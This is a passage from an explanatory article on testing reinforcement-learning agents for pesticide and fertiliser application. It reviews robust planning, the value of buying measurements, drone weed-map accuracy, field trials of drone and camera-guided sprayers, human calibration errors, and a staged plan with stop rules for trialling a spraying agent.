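Lobo and colleagues also describe the *optimizer's curse*, a reason why plans based on little data tend to perform worse than expected. If three products are all worth 10, but a small trial rates them at 7, 10 and 13, a planner picks the third and gets 3 less than it expected. This bias arises whenever a program chooses the highest of several uncertain estimates, and it draws an agent towards the least-tested treatments. The team proved that maximising the average return across the plausible models removes the bias on average, if the range of models is right.

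Later work has improved on the 2020 method. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) used a similar pest problem and scored each policy by the return it reached or exceeded in 95% of a separate set of test models. The paper's new method scored about −4,600 and the soft-robust method about −6,900. Several of the most cautious methods scored around −9,000, even though the measure was designed to reward caution. Those methods guard against a very wide range of pest behaviour, including combinations that are very unlikely given the data, and they give up too much return in the likelier cases.

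*Solving Multi-Model MDPs by Coordinate Ascent and Dynamic Programming* (2024) maximises the average return over 1,000 models of the pest, without emphasising bad cases. Its program revises the weight of each model according to the time and the pest level. If pests are abundant after ten steps, for example, models with fast growth get more weight. On 1,000 fresh models, the program's average return was −361, compared with −704 for planning with the average model. A planner that knew the true model each time would have averaged −168, so accounting for the uncertainty closed nearly two-thirds of the gap.

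All these results are simulated profits or losses, so they do not show which policies sprayed more. Caution can increase or reduce spraying. In the invented example below, ten models are equally likely, and the figures are total losses.

| What is uncertain | Action | Loss in nine models | Loss in the tenth | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the pest spreads | Spray | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
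| | Hold off | 5 | 55 | 10 | 55 |
| Whether spraying kills the pest's predators | Spray | 5 | 55 | 10 | 55 |
| | Hold off | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A cautious agent sprays when the uncertainty is about the pest and holds off when it is about the treatment, while an agent that minimises the average loss does the opposite. If a designer varies the pest's growth rate in training but never the chemical's side effects, a cautious agent will therefore tend to spray more.

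Both experiments by Lobo's teams treat the reward as known. Robust training of this kind can prepare an agent for a pest that spreads unexpectedly fast, but not for drift or residue that the reward leaves out. In the codling moth orchard, caution likewise could not make up for a reward that omitted the cost of spraying.

### Paying for better information

An agent can sometimes pay to reduce uncertainty instead of planning around it. In the field with 370 alarms, it could send a person to check each flagged square before spraying. Suppose the pest destroys the whole crop on a square, so that spraying on every alarm is worthwhile without a check. A reliable check then prevents an unnecessary treatment, which costs 10 including outside harm, in the 77% of cases where the alarm is false, so each visit is worth up to 7.7.

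An agent whose reward includes only the chemical's price of 1 would value the same visit at 0.77. If a visit costs 3, this agent sprays without looking. Leaving harm out of the reward thus leads to overspraying in a second way, because the agent places almost no value on learning that a square is healthy.

In *To Measure or Not*, Baja, Kallenberg and Athanasiadis (2025) trained agents to choose each week how much nitrogen to give a simulated field of Dutch wheat and which crop or soil measurements to buy. The realistic prices, in kilograms of wheat, were 5 for leaf area or soil moisture, 20 for soil nitrogen or the crop's nitrogen uptake, and 25 for plant weight. Agents could also buy a random number unrelated to the crop for 10. Every agent could apply at most 200 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare.

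| Price of measuring | Measurements per season | Median yield (t/ha) |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 144 | 7.86 |
| 10 each | 11 | 7.59 |
| Realistic, 5 to 25 | 12 | 7.46 |
| 60 each | 0.3 | 6.63 |
| Fixed schedule, no measuring | 0 | 7.30 |

At realistic prices, the agent bought mostly leaf area and soil moisture, the two cheapest measurements, and it started measuring close to flowering, when the grain begins to form. It bought the random number about once every five years. When measurements were free, it took the random number about as often as the useful ones, since it gained nothing by declining.

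The benefit of measuring was modest. Multiplying the charge for each type of measurement by the number taken gives a total of about 77 kilograms of wheat a season, roughly half of this agent's 160-kilogram advantage in median yield over the fixed schedule. The confidence intervals for the two yields also overlap widely. When the charge was 60 per measurement, the agent did worse than the fixed schedule, so an agent may be a poor replacement for a sensible routine when the charge for measuring is too high.

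Baja and colleagues assumed exact, immediate measurements and a crop without pests or diseases. A spraying agent would face harder choices, because a pest count is uncertain and can be out of date within days.

Weed maps made from drone photographs can miss many of the weeds in a field. Adhikari and Pinto (2026), in *Can high resolution UAV-derived weed maps replace camera based targeted spray application?*, flew a drone at 65 feet over a fallow field in Montana on three dates and compared its weed maps with counts from a camera mounted near the ground. Simple colour analysis of the drone's photographs missed 41 to 65% of the weeds that the ground camera found. An AI detector located the patches well but missed 78 to 85% of individual weeds. The maps were acceptable in April, but by May and June tall weeds hid the small ones. A sprayer that followed such a map would undertreat small weeds.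 The true miss rates may be higher, because the ground camera presumably missed some weeds too.

### The wheat trial

Hao and colleagues tested their adaptive drone system in a real field, which is rare for spraying policies trained with reinforcement learning. They used three parcels of the same wheat variety, all with more than six mites per plant. On 2 April 2021, they sprayed one parcel with the system's recommended settings and one with an operator's usual settings, and left the small third parcel unsprayed. They counted mites on 100 plants in each parcel before spraying and one, three and seven days afterwards.

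| | System | Usual settings | Unsprayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average spray volume (L/ha) | 12.9 | 15.0 | 0 |
| Mites per 100 plants before | 632 | 668 | 625 |
| Fall in mites after 7 days | 98.1% | 98.8% | 4.3% |

After allowing for the small natural fall in the unsprayed parcel, control was 98.0% with the system and 98.7% with the usual settings. These percentages imply that about 12 mites per 100 plants survived in one parcel and 8 in the other. The unsprayed parcel strengthens the trial because it shows that the mites would not have disappeared by themselves.

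But the trial had only one parcel for each treatment. Any difference in soil, wind or mites between the parcels could have changed the result, and without repeats we can't estimate by how much. Seven days is also too short to detect a resurgence of the pest or an effect on yield. The saving also came with slower flight, at 2 to 4 metres per second instead of 7, so with the same spray width the job would take roughly two to three times as long.

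The system set the volume between 8 and 19 litres per hectare, depending on leaf area. Its formula assumes that all the spray lands on the crop, but test papers on the ground caught some of it. The trial is reasonable evidence that the policy can distribute a treatment more evenly with less liquid, but it did not test whether an agent can decide which areas need treatment.

### What camera-guided sprayers achieve

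Commercial camera-guided sprayers do make that decision, though without a learned policy. Universities have tested them more thoroughly, and the savings vary enormously.

*Targeted weed management with precision sprayers in corn and soybean* (Leise, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in Nebraska with several plots per treatment in random order. In 2022, a sprayer from the company Greeneye saved 87 to 94% of the herbicide in its spot-spraying tank. In 2023, John Deere's See & Spray saved at most 5%. The difference probably came mostly from the amount of weeds rather than the machines. The team had applied a residual herbicide before the first trial, which left little to spray, but not before the second, when weeds were widespread.

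Iowa State University Extension and Outreach's *Herbicide Savings From Precision Spraying Technology* also reports that savings in a demonstration on five soybean fields ranged from 43.9 to 90.6%, depending on how weedy the field was. A designer who tested an agent only in clean fields could therefore report large savings that have little to do with the agent's skill.

Spot spraying and full spraying gave statistically similar weed control in the Nebraska trials. In 2022, for example, control of giant foxtail, a common grass weed, was rated 94% with spot spraying and 99% with full spraying. Taken at face value, these ratings mean that 6% of the weeds survived instead of 1%. A trial with few plots can easily fail to confirm such a difference, but the surviving weeds could lead to more weeds the following year if they set seed. For this reason, Leise and colleagues advise growers to put good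 coverage ahead of savings.

Kansas State University's *Site-Specific Weed Management and Targeted Sprayers* describes how the operator of another machine, ONE SMART SPRAY, can choose between missing fewer weeds and having fewer false alarms. The "efficacy" setting sprays more of the plants that are hard to classify, and the "savings" setting sprays fewer. In the university's 2023 trial, spot spraying alone cost the least but controlled weeds less well than programmes that also sprayed the whole field with a residual or foliar herbicide. The Weed Science Society of America's *Smart Sprayer Study Confirms AI’s Cost-Cutting Capabilities* (2026), which summarises trials of this machine in Kansas and Illinois, reports lower costs without worse weed control. It adds that residual herbicides and a second pass are still important.

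The Kansas machine was also set to spray everything where tall maize hid the ground between the rows. This partly explains why it saved only about $17 an acre in maize, compared with $50 in soybeans. Spraying hidden ground is a sensible default if a missed weed costs more than a wasted treatment, but beside a stream or a house the machine should leave the square unsprayed and alert a person.

### The human baseline

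An agent should do better than people do now, and people make substantial errors. North Dakota State University's *Spray Equipment and Calibration* (2025) cites a study in that state where 60% of applicators were more than 10% above or below their intended rate, and several were off by 30% or more. In another state, four out of five sprayers had calibration errors, and one in three had mixing errors. The guide gives no dates for these studies, so the figures may not describe modern machines. People also differ in how they judge disease, and Priyadarshi and Khekare put the variation between people rating the same wheat disease at 15 to 20%.

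These errors remain when an agent takes over, because it uses the same nozzles and often a tank that a person has mixed. According to North Dakota State University, some dry products can wear nozzles enough to raise the flow after as little as 50 acres. If worn nozzles released 15% too much, they would apply 14.8 litres per hectare when the agent ordered 12.9, wiping out almost all of the saving in the wheat trial. Testers should therefore calibrate both machines before comparing an agent with a conventional sprayer, or they might credit the agent with an improvement that came from new nozzles.

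### A plan for testing an agent

This literature contains no standard test for a learning sprayer, so the plan below is a proposal based on the failures described above.

1. **Simulation with deliberate errors.** Testers run the finished policy on pest models that it never met in training, with infestation at 0, 5 and 25% of squares and with a camera that misses one pest much more often than the others.
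2. **Advice only.** For a season, the agent records what it would spray while the grower carries on as usual. This is safe, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the grower had followed the advice.
3. **Small plots with human approval.** The agent proposes treatments and a person accepts or rejects them. Testers assign strips at random to the agent, to conventional spraying and to no treatment, and they repeat the set in several parts of the field.
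4. **Limited independent spraying.** The agent treats a larger area without approval for each square, while the comparison strips and the inspections continue.

An untreated strip shows whether the field needed spraying, and comparing the agent's results with a conventionally sprayed strip shows the losses caused by its misses. The strips have to be wide enough that drift and moving insects do not distort the comparison. A person should treat the untreated strips if the pest there threatens the rest of the field.

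Requiring a person's approval gives only limited protection. Reviewing 370 alarms at one minute each would take more than six hours, and most would be false, so a tired reviewer might start to accept or reject everything. Grouping neighbouring squares into patches would shorten the list. Including a few squares that a scout has already checked would make it possible to test whether the reviewer was still paying attention.

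Testers also need measurements that are not used to calculate the reward, such as hand counts at random sites, harvest weight and spray collectors outside the field. Finding missed infestations takes a large sample. In the field of 2,000 squares, 15 of the 1,630 unflagged squares are infested. An inspector who checked 100 unflagged squares at random would have nearly a 40% chance of finding no infestation. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the inspector would need to check about 300.

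Testers should sample for pesticide residues in the squares the agent sprayed most often or most recently, where residues are likely to be highest, and in a few random squares. No one should sell the crop until the results are back. If the agent sprays fungicide on cereals, the grain also needs a test for fungal toxins.

The team should write down what will stop the trial before it begins, because people are tempted to explain away a bad result after seeing it. The thresholds below are examples.

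| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| Flow differs from the command by more than 10% | The machine stops and a person checks the nozzles and valves |
| Something blocks the camera, or the wind gauge fails | The machine skips the square and records it for a person |
| The camera flags twice as many squares as usual | A scout inspects the field before any more spraying |
| Unsprayed squares hold more pests than the team agreed to accept | The agent goes back to giving advice only |
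| A residue sample exceeds 80% of the legal limit | The grower holds the crop and the agent stops spraying it |

Pests can keep damaging the crop after the agent is stopped, so the grower needs a conventional sprayer and an operator ready to take over. After a change to the reward, the camera or the policy, the agent should return to the first stage, since a small change in training can produce very different behaviour. The comparison strips should stay in place for at least a second season, because pest resurgence, surviving weed seeds and early signs of resistance may not appear in the first.
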